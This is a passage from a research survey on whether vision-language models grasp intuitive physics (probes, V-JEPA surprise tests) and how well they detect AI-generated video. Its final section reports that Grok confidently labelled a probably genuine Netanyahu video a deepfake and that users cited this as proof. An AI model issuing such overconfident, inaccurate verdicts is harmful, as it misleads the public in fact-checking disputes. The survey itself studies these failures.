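| A prior, the model's built-in assumption about what usually happens, overrides the evidence | The errors lean towards the ordinary event, and a new prompt shifts them |

Wang and colleagues' prompts, which shifted the verdicts without making the larger models noticeably better judges, gave some support to the last cause.

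*Debias in Text, Believe Your Eyes* (2026) tests for a prior differently, using pictures that contradict common sense. Three models answered each question eight times, and the share of questions with at least one right answer was 15 to 22 percentage points higher than with a single attempt. The paper concludes that the models perceive the evidence and suppress it. But repeated attempts also help a model that is guessing. On questions with two options, random guessing would produce at least one right answer 99.6% of the time in eight attempts, compared with 50% in one. The result shows that the models do not always repeat their wrong answers, but it does not show that they saw the right ones.

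### Probing

A wrong answer looks the same whether the encoder or the language model caused it, so researchers examine the model's internal features with probes. A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict a label, such as "impossible", from those features while the model stays unchanged.

The researchers run labelled clips through the model and record the features at one layer. They usually average these over all patches and frames, which leaves one list of perhaps a thousand numbers per clip, *x*. They train the probe on most of the clips and test it on the rest. The simplest kind, a linear probe, computes

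score = w · x + b,

where *w* holds one weight per feature and *b* is a constant, and calls the clip impossible if the score is above zero. Stronger probes add a layer of their own or read the patches one by one instead of averaging them.

### "Pixels to Principles"

In *Pixels to Principles*, Ballout, Jassim and Bruni (2025) probed three sizes each of the open models InternVL2.5, LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2.5-VL. They first asked the models about GRASP's clips, showing ten frames of each. No model averaged more than 54%, and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, which they could not probe, scored 53.7%.

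The models that failed GRASP in 2023 could not identify which way a ball was rolling. Qwen2.5-VL-72B got 99.4% of these questions right when the researchers compared the probabilities it gave to the possible answers, but only 52.5% when it wrote its answer freely and 41.7% when it described the clip first. These results show, without a probe, that the model had the information but often failed to report it.

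Ballout and colleagues then trained probes with one hidden layer on features from the end of the vision encoder, from just after the connector, and from the last layer of the language model, once with a short prompt and once with a detailed one. The detailed prompt described what to look for, such as a dropped ball stopping implausibly in mid-air. On the encoder's features, the probes reached 85.0% for InternVL2.5-78B, 80.2% for LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B and 70.8% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. In all nine models, the probes did worse on the language model's features with the detailed prompt than on the encoder's. Scores usually fell after the connector too, but they rose in two of the InternVL models.

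Ballout and colleagues conclude that the encoders capture the difference between plausible and implausible clips, but the language models fail to use it. The probes used the same ten frames as the models, so missing frames cannot be the main explanation for the models' failures on GRASP.

The comparison favours the probe, though, because it was trained on about 3,300 labelled clips of the same 16 kinds of scene, while the models had no labelled examples. A probe could learn a separate rule for each scene, such as "if the ball is high up in the late frames, answer implausible", and such a rule might not work for a dropped cup. Ballout and colleagues report no test on a kind of scene absent from the training clips.

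Averaging also discards the order of the frames if the encoder processes each one separately, as many do. A good probe score then shows that the features encode what appeared in the clip, such as a ball in mid-air, but does not show that they encode the order of events.

On IntPhys 2, every probe performed at chance, on both the encoder's features and the language model's. This result doesn't show that the language model is at fault, and it doesn't prove that the encoder misses the violations either. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) points out that averaging can hide information that another probe would recover.

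### Unused evidence in still pictures

The problem may not be specific to physics. In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) asked two models for the colour, material or shape of an object in a picture. When a model answered wrongly, they used a probe to check whether its features at the object's position still favoured the right word, such as "red", over the other candidates. The features favoured the right word in 84.4% of LLaVA-1.6-7B's errors and 70.0% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's.

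Because a probe can be fooled, the researchers also made the object harder to see, for instance by blurring it, and counted how often the probe then found no evidence. This gives a lower bound:

share of errors with unused evidence ≥ 1 − (share where the probe finds nothing) / (share where it finds nothing once the object is obscured).

If the probe detects no evidence in 30% of errors, and in 77% once the object is obscured, then the model encoded evidence it did not use in at least 61% of errors. This matches the lower bound reported for Qwen; the bound for LLaVA is 77.5%. Increasing the models' attention to the object corrected errors twice as often when the probe had detected evidence as when it had not.

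In *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026) tested more directly what determines an answer by exchanging internal states and checking whether the output changed. A probe could recover the right answer from the language model's middle layers, but only exchanges in the late layers changed the output.

*The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) offers weaker evidence. Probes on the encoders distinguished altered from unaltered pictures 72 to 79% of the time, on a set of 83 pictures where the alterations barely affected the models' answers. The study subtracts the percentage of answers that changed from the probes' accuracy and calls the difference, 66 to 71 points, a gap between encoder and language model. But random guessing would score 50%, so most of that gap would remain even if the encoders had captured nothing about the alterations.

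A colour is also much simpler evidence than a physical violation. It is visible in one place in one picture, while a model can recognise many violations only by comparing several frames.

### Seeing and predicting

If a model sees the objects correctly, it should be better at predicting what they will do. Bagdonaviciute and Vineet (2025), in *Does Physics Knowledge Emerge in Frontier Models?*, tested this with simulated clips from Physion and Physion++ that stop early. The main question was whether one object would reach another, for example whether a red cone would get to a yellow mat. Five further true-or-false questions separately tested perception (three questions, such as whether a wall had a hole in it) and physics (two questions, such as which way the cone would move next).

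Perception made little difference. Across six models, accuracy on the main question was between 2.5 points lower and 3.4 points higher on clips where the model had passed all three perception questions. The table shows the results for the physics questions, on 2,110 clips:

| | Passed both physics questions (%) | Main question right, if passed (%) | Main question right, if not (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
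| GPT-4o | 40 | 56.3 | 54.4 |
| OpenAI o1 | 33 | 60.1 | 48.6 |
| VideoLLaVA | 25 | 58.0 | 49.2 |
| VideoLLaVA-Next | 13 | 38.4 | 36.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 26 | 48.0 | 51.7 |
| InternVL | 25 | 47.8 | 48.9 |

Bagdonaviciute and Vineet conclude that the models have perceptual and physical skills but do not combine them. However, guessing would also produce most of the figures. A model that guesses on two true-or-false questions gets both right 25% of the time. VideoLLaVA, Qwen and InternVL passed at that rate, so their passes are not evidence of skill. If a model guesses on the main question, its score there cannot depend on any other skill it has.

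o1 predicted outcomes better where it had the physics right, by 11.5 points, about five times the standard error. VideoLLaVA's gap of 8.8 points is harder to interpret, because a habit of answering "true" to both sets of questions could also produce it. There is stronger evidence that identifying the objects is not enough to predict the outcome. GPT-4o identified all the relevant objects in 47% of clips, but on those clips it was right about the outcome only 56% of the time.

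PhysVista shows a similar split in a newer model, GPT-6 Sol, which improved at ordering frames but not at predicting what came next.

### Prediction error as surprise

V-JEPA, from Meta, has no language component that could fail to use its features. It trains on videos with large blocks hidden. An encoder turns the visible part into features, and a second network, the predictor, uses them to estimate the features of the hidden part. The predictor learns to match the features that a slowly updated copy of the encoder produces from the uncovered video. Because the model predicts features instead of pixels, it can leave out unpredictable detail, such as the flicker of leaves.

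To turn this into a measure of surprise, *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* compares the predicted features of the next few frames with the features that the encoder computes from them:

surprise = average of |predicted feature − actual feature|.

The researchers repeat this along the whole clip. In a matched pair, they count the clip with the higher average as the model's choice of the impossible one, so chance accuracy is 50%.

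V-JEPA scored 98% on IntPhys, 66% on GRASP and 62% on InfLevel, which uses real footage. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Qwen2-VL, which were shown both clips of a pair and had to identify the impossible one, did little better than untrained networks. The untrained networks are a useful baseline because they reached 58% on GRASP's scenes about support, presumably because of crude visual differences between the clips.

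The averages combine very different results across properties. Smaller versions of V-JEPA scored 98% on those support scenes and 75% on gravity, but did not significantly beat untrained networks on solidity, collisions or constant colour. The scores are somewhat inflated because the researchers chose the number of past frames that worked best for each property.

The training recipe does not seem to matter much. *Rethinking JEPA* (2025) reports comparable results for a model trained to predict the features of a second, fixed network.

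### What raises the prediction error

Hu and colleagues object that violations such as teleportation also break the usual statistics of motion in video, so a high error need not reflect knowledge of physics. Their tests with flipped clips supported V-JEPA on GRASP but not on IntPhys.

Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026), in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, separated the motion from its lawfulness. They rendered a sphere falling towards either a solid platform or an opening, and in each case it either stopped at platform height or fell through. V-JEPA 2 saw the first 12 frames and predicted the other 36:

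| | The sphere stops | The sphere falls through |
|---|---|---|
| Solid platform | Possible, higher error | Impossible, lower error |
| Opening | Impossible, higher error | Possible, lower error |

The error was higher whenever the sphere stopped, whether or not anything was there to stop it. A model that just extends the existing motion would give the same result. Anyone who tested only the opening would have concluded that V-JEPA 2 understands support.

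Hristov and colleagues also set a fixed threshold above which a clip counts as impossible, as someone checking a single clip would need to do. The threshold gave a balanced accuracy of 53.9% and wrongly flagged about 69% of the possible clips as impossible. In another test, replacing a moving clip with one frozen frame often raised the error, and shifting the colours of a whole clip lowered it.

*Probing Where Surprise Happens* shows that a model's score can depend heavily on where its errors are measured. A model trained on infants' head-camera video scored about 80% on continuity when errors across the whole picture counted, but 54% when only errors at the violation did. Bordes and colleagues found that V-JEPA's error rose when a ball entered the scene and sped up, but was no higher when the ball failed to reappear from behind an obstacle. They suspect that nearly 200 frames is too far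 back for the model to use.

*Temporal Reversal Asymmetry*, a short workshop paper, compared V-JEPA 2's prediction error on simulated clips played forwards and backwards. The difference was close to zero for motion that looks equally natural in reverse, and largest where objects visibly lost energy throughout the clip. So prediction error does respond to some physical regularities, but a high value can have many other causes.

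### Different kinds of pretraining

A model's features may contain more than its prediction error shows. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (June 2026) compares probes on models pretrained in three ways: V-JEPA predicts hidden features, VideoMAE fills in hidden pixels, and LTX-Video generates video by removing noise. The table gives the best layer's score for one model of each kind, scored on whole groups of four clips for IntPhys 2 (chance 17%) and on whole pairs for MVP (chance 25%).

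| | V-JEPA (%) | VideoMAE (%) | LTX-Video (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IntPhys 2, linear probe | 48.4 | 31.4 | 49.7 |
| IntPhys 2, probe that reads frames in order | 64.7 | 73.9 | 48.4 |
| MVP, linear probe | 47.5 | 35.8 | 50.2 |
| MVP, probe that reads frames in order | 95.0 | 91.9 | 83.0 |

No kind of pretraining does best on every test. The IntPhys 2 test has only 51 groups, so each score has a standard error of 6 or 7 points, and VideoMAE's lead there could be due to chance. But a model trained to fill in pixels can clearly encode this information, even though VideoMAEv2, which also predicts pixels, did badly when researchers relied on its prediction error.

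The MVP clips in this study come from InfLevel, GRASP and IntPhys. On InfLevel and GRASP, V-JEPA's surprise is higher for the impossible clip about two times in three. A probe trained on V-JEPA's features, using about 3,000 pairs of the same types, classifies both clips correctly in 95% of pairs. Either the predictor fails to use most of the information the encoder captures, or the probe learned much of the task from its labels.

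In control tests, the probe's scores fell to around chance when the researchers trained it on shuffled labels, so its flexibility alone did not explain its success. Repeating a single frame lowered every score, which rules out most static clues. Shuffling the frames lowered scores on MVP, but on IntPhys 2 it made no difference to one version of V-JEPA, which suggests that its probe did not rely on the order of events.

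Results also depend on which layer is probed. In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) found that the accuracy of probes on V-JEPA 2 rises from near chance to 85–95% on IntPhys about a third of the way through the encoder, and that the signal then fades towards the output. Ballout and colleagues probed only the end of the vision encoder, so they may have missed information in earlier layers. Even similar linear probes can give different results. On IntPhys 2, Hristov and colleagues classified 58% of single clips correctly with V-JEPA 2 and were at chance with VideoMAEv2, whereas the June study recovered more from VideoMAEv2.

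### Why readable information may go unused

An encoder computes its features from the pixels, so it cannot add information about a clip that the video file lacked. A strong enough classifier with enough labelled clips could learn to detect physics violations from the file itself, so detecting them from the encoder's features does not show that the encoder understands physics. A successful probe shows that the encoder has made the information easier to extract, but not that the rest of the model uses it.

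To answer it, researchers have to change the information and see what happens to the model's behaviour, and some interventions fall short of that. Alam (2026), in *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors*, trained a linear probe on VideoMAE and then added the probe's own weights, scaled to length 1 and multiplied by α, to the model's features. The probe's verdict could be pushed either way. It had to be, because

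w · (x + αw/|w|) + b = (w · x + b) + α|w|,

so a positive α always raises the score. The same would happen with a probe trained on random labels. Adding the weights after the layer that the probe reads had no effect, but by then the model has already computed that layer.

Joseph and colleagues stopped certain parts of V-JEPA 2 from comparing nearby moments in the video. A probe's accuracy on IntPhys then fell from 78.3% to 51.9%, while accuracy at recognising objects in photographs fell only from 33.7% to 30.3%. This is good evidence that those parts produce the plausibility signal. It does not show that the model uses the signal, because the researchers again measured a probe's output.

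A convincing test of a vision-language model would swap the features that distinguish a possible clip from its impossible counterpart, as Zhou and colleagues did with ordinary questions, and check whether the model's own answer changes. It would also use a kind of violation absent from the probe's training data. None of these studies did both, so the claim that language models fail to use physical information their encoders have captured is plausible for simple scenes like GRASP's and untested for harder ones.

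## Tests of telling AI-generated video from real video

A vision-language model can recognise a generated clip from clues such as garbled lettering or a logo that names the generator, without noticing anything impossible in it. Other clues come from how the test was built. If most of the fakes show dragons and most of the real clips show kitchens, or if the two groups were compressed with different software, a model can score well without any skill that would help a newsroom.

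### Fifteen kinds of evidence

*GenVideoLens* (Zou, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested which clues models can use. Reviewers picked 400 convincing clips from about 11,000 generated ones, and 100 clips from about 8,000 real ones. Seven graduate students judged each generated clip on 15 points, such as whether its texture, shadows and order of events looked authentic. The clips lasted one to five seconds, and eleven models answered the same questions one at a time from eight frames of each clip.

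The scores below are F1 for faults, measured against the annotators' judgements. BusterX++ is an open model trained to detect fakes. The last column shows the best score among the eight general open models, and the best model varies by row.

| | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | BusterX++ | Best general open model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texture | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.48 |
| Edges and contours | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.45 | 0.39 |
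| Materials | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.31 |
| Local smears and splices | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.58 |
| Depth of field and background | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| Readable text | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| Composition | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Colour | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.21 |
| Lighting and shadows | 0.19 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.19 |
| Reflection, refraction and parallax | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.23 |
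| Consistency between frames | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.39 | 0.27 |
| Faces and movement | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.17 |
| Temporal logic | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.15 |
| Physical interaction | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.11 | 0.36 |
| Real-world logic | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.56 |

Zou and colleagues conclude that models handle surface appearance fairly well but are weak on optics, physical interaction and timing. The table supports this less firmly than it seems to, because F1 depends on how common a fault is. If a share *p* of the clips has a certain fault, a model that reports the fault every time scores

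F1 = 2p / (1 + p).

This is 0.18 if a tenth of the clips have the fault and 0.67 if half do. A low score for shadows may therefore be partly because few clips had wrong shadows. It is safer to compare models on the same type of fault. GPT-5 and Gemini score well above the general open models on texture, text and consistency between frames, but not on lighting or reflections.

On real-world logic, the small open model LLaVA-OneVision scored 0.56 and GPT-5 scored 0.17. Zou and colleagues suggest that small models apply simple rules, such as that fish do not walk on land, while larger ones accept an impossible event if it looks coherent. They also found that the commercial models often reported faint colour noise that the annotators had ignored. Some of those reports may have been correct, so disagreement with the annotators is not always an error. The scores for the 15 points come only from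 generated clips, so they do not measure how often a model would report the same faults in real footage.

### Frame order and motion

If a model follows events over time, shuffling a video's frames should lower its score. Zou and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B. On physical interaction, InternVL scored 0.36 with the eight frames in order, 0.36 with them shuffled and 0.38 with repeated frames. Qwen scored 0.19, 0.17 and 0.16 in the same three conditions.

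Giving the models every frame instead of eight had mixed effects. Qwen's score rose from 0.19 to 0.25 on physical interaction but fell from 0.27 to 0.07 on consistency between frames, while InternVL's fell on physical interaction and rose on consistency. The order of the frames made almost no difference, whether the models received eight frames or all of them.

Zou and colleagues infer that the models judge frames one by one. That may be true, but shuffling the frames also wouldn't lower the score of a model that is guessing, and most of these scores are low enough to be consistent with guessing.

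The models also received two pictures of the motion for pairs of neighbouring frames, one showing which pixels had changed and the other showing the direction and speed of movement. Accuracy was 51% for Qwen and 49% for InternVL. The reported precision and F1 imply that Qwen flagged only about 6% of the fakes and InternVL about 12%, so both still labelled nearly every video real.

### Asking everything at once

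Asking about texture, shadows and motion in a single prompt might save a checker time. When Zou and colleagues combined five, ten or all 15 questions in one prompt, the two models answered either yes to every question or no to every question for more than 90% of clips.

A model that usually answers "authentic" will give some matching answers by chance. If it gave that answer 95% of the time, independently for each question, all five answers would match in 77% of clips, but all 15 would match in only 46%. The observed rate for 15 questions is far higher, so the answers must influence one another, possibly because a model writes them in sequence and tends to continue as it began. Fifteen matching answers are therefore closer to a single judgment than to 15 independent ones.

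The 15 points did not reliably improve the overall verdict either. The table shows the accuracy on real clips, then on generated ones, with the balanced accuracy in brackets, all in per cent:

| | Asked directly | After judging the 15 points |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 96 / 53 (74.5) | 94 / 43 (68.5) |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 91 / 49 (70.0) | 0 / 100 (50.0) |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 79 / 60 (69.5) | 89 / 60 (74.5) |
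| InternVL3.5-8B | 96 / 28 (62.0) | 94 / 22 (58.0) |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 55 / 64 (59.5) | 85 / 34 (59.5) |
| Video-LLaVA-7B | 96 / 12 (54.0) | 92 / 10 (51.0) |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B | 88 / 16 (52.0) | 9 / 96 (52.5) |

With the longer prompt, Qwen2.5-VL-7B labeled every clip as generated, including the real ones. Because 80% of the clips are generated, its plain accuracy rose from 58% to 80%. Zou and colleagues count it among the models that improved because of this rise.

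LLaVA-NeXT-Video did almost the same, which casts doubt on its result in *CoCoVideo* (2026). That paper chose the model as part of a detector after it scored 95.4% on 500 clips with obvious violations of physics. All 500 were fakes, so a model that always answered "fake" would have scored 100%. In GenVideoLens, LLaVA-NeXT-Video caught 16% or 96% of the fakes depending on the prompt.

### Results by generator

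In *Your One-Stop Solution for AI-Generated Video Detection*, Ma, Xue and colleagues (2026) covered 31 generators, more than any of the studies above. Their benchmark, AIGVDBench, has more than 440,000 videos. They compared 11 vision-language models with 22 specialised detectors, networks that output only a score for how likely a clip is to be fake. They trained the specialised detectors on clips from one generator, Open-Sora, and tested them on the others.

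For specialised detectors, the study reports AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen fake gets a higher score than a randomly chosen real clip. For vision-language models, it reports accuracy on equal numbers of real and generated clips. Chance is 50% for both. AUC favours the specialised detectors somewhat, because they do not have to commit to a cut-off between real and fake. DeCoF and Effort are two of these detectors. Some examples, in per cent:

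| Generator | InternVL3-8B | DeepSeek-VL2 | DeCoF (AUC) | Effort (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Closed generators* | | | | |
| Sora | 51.8 | 71.1 | 69.6 | 92.8 |
| Gen-2 | 47.6 | 70.5 | 51.9 | 95.8 |
| Gen-3 | 55.8 | 75.1 | 66.7 | 91.8 |
| Luma | 58.5 | 76.2 | 78.8 | 92.1 |
| Jimeng | 54.3 | 71.4 | 32.1 | 97.0 |
| Kling | 63.0 | 79.2 | 77.3 | 94.8 |
| Pika | 67.8 | 88.5 | 80.3 | 89.2 |
| Mean of all 11 | 56.4 | 75.4 | 72.9 | 94.1 |
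| *Open generators* | | | | |
| HunyuanVideo | 54.0 | 50.1 | 79.8 | 85.4 |
| Wan 2.1 | 52.5 | 49.6 | 72.9 | 78.6 |
| VideoCrafter, from text | 67.1 | 51.1 | 90.8 | 99.6 |
| VideoCrafter, from a picture | 62.6 | 55.3 | 45.2 | 58.3 |
| Mean of all 20 | 55.5 | 51.5 | 82.6 | 87.5 |

No vision-language model averaged more than 55.5% accuracy on videos from the open generators. Many replies contained no usable verdict, either because they only described the video or because they repeated the same text endlessly. Ma and colleagues scored each such reply as 50% correct, so a score near 50% can mean that a model guessed, gave one answer every time or failed to answer.

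DeepSeek-VL2 looks like an exception, scoring 75.4% on the closed generators. Ma and colleagues examined this result using 200 Luma clips and 200 real ones. With the usual question, the model correctly classified 58% of the fakes and 95.5% of the real clips. When they asked it to explain its verdict in its own words, it detected none of the fakes. When they asked which of six aspects of video quality had influenced its verdict, it labeled 99.5% of the fakes and all of the real clips as fake.

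The researchers suspect that DeepSeek-VL2 had seen clips from commercial generators in training. Its advantage on the closed-generator clips may also come from their subject matter, since they include official demonstrations and users' own creations on any subject. Each open-generator clip shares its description with a real clip, and the model's advantage disappears on that set.

*Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* shows that specialised detectors can also perform poorly. Its benchmark, RA-Bench, pairs 1,830 real clips of wars, storms and other events with fakes that nine generators made from the first frames of real clips. The researchers applied the same kind of compression to all the clips and removed the sound. Seven specialised detectors had scored 67.6 to 98.6% AUC on earlier benchmarks. On RA-Bench, their average AUC ranged from 43.9 to 57.3%,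 depending on the generator.

Gemini 3.1 Pro did slightly better than any of them, with a balanced accuracy of 63.4%. Its accuracy ranged from 54.3% on clips from Seedance 2.0 to 74.5% on clips from LTX. Reviewers also did worst on Seedance clips, recognising only 40.7% of them as generated. Gemini scored 54.7% on the 633 fakes that all five reviewers had taken for real, so it would be little help with the clips people find hardest to identify.

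Vision-language models specially trained to detect fake videos caught 46.0% of them, but only 1.4% after researchers simulated what happens to a clip as it spreads on social media.

### Visible watermarks

Some generators put a visible mark on their videos. Relying on it is reasonable, since it usually does identify a fake, but a forger can remove it or add one to real footage. Wang, Liu and Sun (2025), in *RobustSora*, measured what happens to detectors when someone does. They trained ten models, three of them vision-language models, on unmarked real clips and watermarked fakes. They then erased the marks from some new fakes and added a Sora 2 watermark to some new real clips. The table includes the best specialised detector, DuB3D-FF, for comparison:

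| | Fakes caught, mark left in (%) | Fakes caught, mark erased (%) | Real clips accepted, unmarked (%) | Real clips accepted, mark added (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 26.1 | 22.4 | 83.4 | 85.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 57.4 | 51.8 | 76.4 | 73.8 |
| Video-LLaVA-7B | 71.2 | 61.8 | 60.2 | 53.5 |
| DuB3D-FF | 78.4 | 69.3 | 86.4 | 77.8 |

All ten models caught fewer fakes when the watermarks were erased. The eraser fills the gap with invented pixels, which could also confuse a detector, so Wang and colleagues tested erasing an equally large patch elsewhere in the picture. This lowered the detection rate by at most 2 points. Removing the watermarks lowered it most for Sora 2 videos, by 11 to 14 points, compared with 3 to 6 points for Pika and Open-Sora 2. On real clips, the changes for the two Qwen models were small enough to be chance.

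The models kept most of their ability to tell fake videos from real ones when the watermarks were erased. Balanced accuracy fell from 66.9% to 64.1% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a loss of about a sixth of its margin over chance, and from 65.7% to 61.0% for Video-LLaVA, a loss of about three tenths. The training data also encouraged the models to rely on watermarks, because every fake in it had its original watermark. A chatbot without such training may use a watermark differently, for example by reading the word "Sora".

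### Right verdicts with wrong reasons

People may take a detailed explanation of a verdict as evidence for it. In *Verus-Insight*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026) checked such explanations against human annotations. For their test set, Verus-Bench, annotators went through generated clips frame by frame and recorded when and where each visible fault appeared. The researchers also used RewardData, an older set with human annotations. A model's fault score is the F1 between the faults it reports and those the annotators recorded, and any fault it reports in a real clip counts as wrong.

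The table compares these scores with balanced accuracy, in per cent, in judging whether a clip is AI-generated. It includes two other detection benchmarks, Artifact-Bench and ViF-Bench. VideoVeritas and Verus-Insight are open models specially trained for detection.

| | Artifact-Bench, verdict | ViF-Bench, verdict | RewardData, verdict | RewardData, faults | Verus-Bench, verdict | Verus-Bench, faults |
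|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.6 | 53.0 | 51.6 | 11.0 | 51.0 | 18.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 53.6 | 62.7 | 93.8 | 18.1 | 89.1 | 23.5 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 66.8 | 72.2 | 90.5 | 25.5 | 88.0 | 27.6 |
| VideoVeritas | 61.4 | 57.9 | 91.1 | 8.5 | 79.2 | 5.3 |
| Verus-Insight | 66.6 | 60.5 | 94.8 | 35.4 | 89.1 | 16.0 |

On RewardData, VideoVeritas gave the right verdict about nine times in ten, but only about one in 21 of the faults it named matched an annotated one. For GPT-5.5, about one in nine matched. These match rates may understate the models' accuracy, since annotators record the most noticeable faults and a model could name a real one that they left out. Verus-Insight's lead on RewardData is explained by its training data, which included 2,000 clips from the same collection. On Verus-Bench, all three commercial models named faults more accurately than Verus-Insight did.

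A model can list the right thing to inspect and still fail to report the fault. Zhang and colleagues also had the models list what they would inspect. When the list from Qwen3-VL-8B, a general model, covered a real fault, the model reported that fault in only 45% of cases on Verus-Bench and 30% on RewardData.

A model's verdicts can improve while its explanations get worse. When the researchers left the explicit inspection list out of one stage of Verus-Insight's training, its balanced accuracy on Verus-Bench rose from 89.1% to 90.6%, but its fault score fell from 16.0% to 13.8%.

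*Artifact-Bench* (Tang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap with multiple-choice questions. Given a list of six faults, models had to pick every one that appeared in a generated clip. Gemini 3.1 Pro got the whole set right for 9.8% of clips, and human experts for 80.3%. Random guessing would succeed about 1.6% of the time. When asked whether a clip was generated, Gemini scored 74.0% and the experts 93.6%.

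In this benchmark, Gemini scored higher on the hardest real-or-generated clips (77.2%) than on the easiest (68.4%), while the experts got worse, as expected. Tang and colleagues take this as a sign that models rely on superficial clues, but the mixture of clips could also be responsible. Seven open models scored exactly 35.6% on the hardest level, as they would if they called every clip real and 35.6% of the clips were real. If the share of real clips differs between levels, the accuracy of a model biased toward one answer will change with that share, regardless of difficulty.

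When a model names the time and place of a fault in a video, a checker can look there. If the fault is absent, the model's stated reason is wrong, though its verdict may still be correct.

### Newer models

Gemini 3.6 Flash, released in July 2026, is far better than Gemini 3.1 Pro on three of the four benchmarks in the table above and slightly worse on the fourth. For some kinds of clip, the low scores of 2025 models no longer reflect what current models can do. But GPT-5.5 scored 93.8% on RewardData and 53.6% on Artifact-Bench, so no single score shows how well it detects fakes. Artifact-Bench may be harder for GPT-5.5 because it matches each real clip with a generated one of similar content and includes animation as well as lifelike video.

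Sound adds another difficulty. *MOZAIC* (November 2026), a benchmark of deepfakes with picture and sound, tested twelve models. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best on the first task, with 35.6% against a chance level of 25%. It identified 43.6% of the clips in which only the picture was fake, but 7.5% of those in which only the voice was fake. Several open models fell below chance because they answered "real" for nearly every clip. The more recent Gemini 3.8 Flash led on the second task, with 41.0%.

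### Do better judges of physics detect more fakes?

A direct test would compare the same models' scores on a controlled physics benchmark, such as IntPhys 2, and on telling real videos from generated ones. No published study seems to have done this, so the link between the two abilities is an inference.

GenVideoLens comes closest to testing whether models that score better on physical interaction are also better at telling real video from generated video. It reports an F1 score for physical interaction and accuracy on real and generated clips for seven open models. The interaction score has a rank correlation of 0.21 with balanced accuracy and −0.36 with the share of fakes caught. InternVL3.5-8B had the best interaction score and caught 28% of the fakes, while Qwen3-VL-4B had the best balanced accuracy but an interaction score of only 0.15. Texture scores correlated more strongly with balanced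 accuracy, at 0.61. But with seven models, a correlation has to reach about 0.79 to be unlikely to arise by chance, so these figures neither establish a link nor rule one out.

Specialised detectors can recognise many fakes without judging the events shown. Effort, a detector designed for still images, scored 94.1% on the closed generators in AIGVDBench. Building a detector around the physics of motion does not guarantee high accuracy. In RobustSora, two such detectors, NSG-VD and D3, were 74.6% and 72.2% accurate, compared with 82.4% for DuB3D-FF.

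Better physical judgement could still help, since experts found physical errors in most of the generated clips in *Physion-Eval*. A model that detected those errors as reliably as the experts, and rarely reported such errors in real footage, would detect generated clips like these better than any vision-language model tested on RA-Bench. It would still miss fakes without physical errors, and such fakes will become more common as generators improve.

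## How deployed chatbots judge footage

A benchmark tests a model under fixed conditions, but someone who asks ChatGPT, Gemini or Grok about a clip is using a product that may also search the web, read the post around the clip or check the file for a watermark. The company behind the product can change any of this without notice.

### Chatbot answers as proof

Anyone on the social network X can tag Grok, xAI's chatbot, under a post and get a public answer, usually within seconds. Renault, Mosleh and Rand's *@Grok Is This True?* (2026) counts more than 1.5 million English-language fact-checking requests to Grok and a rival bot, Perplexity, between February and September 2025. In *Asking Grok*, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) sorted 169,137 exchanges with Grok from spring 2025 by purpose and found that 17.8% were requests for verification, such as "Is this real?"

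Most of these requests concern a claim rather than the footage itself. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) collected a tenth of the requests to Grok in January and February 2026 that contained phrases such as "is this true". About 5% of the answered requests asked whether an image or video was authentic, which scales up to some 15,000 requests over the two months. The real number must be higher, because the search phrases did not include "is this real" or "is this AI". Of all Grok's answers in the sample, only 30.4% named or linked a source. Another 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches, and the rest gave no evidence.

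In March 2026, during the war with Iran, rumours spread that the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, was dead. A blurry still from a press conference seemed to show him with six fingers, and Grok's replies to users labelled the footage AI-generated, citing the extra finger. Netanyahu then posted a video of himself in a Jerusalem café, holding up both hands. Grok labelled that a deepfake too. *Is The Israeli PM Alive?* (Chowdhury, 2026) reports that users cited Grok's answers in the argument as proof that the footage was fake.

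The café video was almost certainly genuine. The human rights organisation WITNESS sent it to three independent expert teams, who found no significant evidence of AI manipulation. Tuquero (2026), in *A narrative that Netanyahu died spread widely on social media*, matched the beams and shelves in the video to earlier footage of the café, which had also posted its own pictures of the visit. According to the AI Incident Database, Reuters verified the video's location and date.

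Some viewers had rejected the video on grounds of intuitive physics, arguing that Netanyahu's movements should have spilled his coffee or that the coffee in the cup never moved. In an answer that NDTV quotes, Grok was "100 per cent sure" for different reasons: nobody would discuss classified operations in a café, no news outlet had reported the event, and the post itself attributed the clip to unreleased AI technology. According to the same answer, the clip still "looks convincing".

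In June 2025, newspaper photographs showed US troops sleeping on floors in Los Angeles. PolitiFact describes a video in which the narrator cites a screenshot of a chatbot's incorrect analysis as evidence that the pictures came from Afghanistan in 2021.

### Pixels, text and provenance signals

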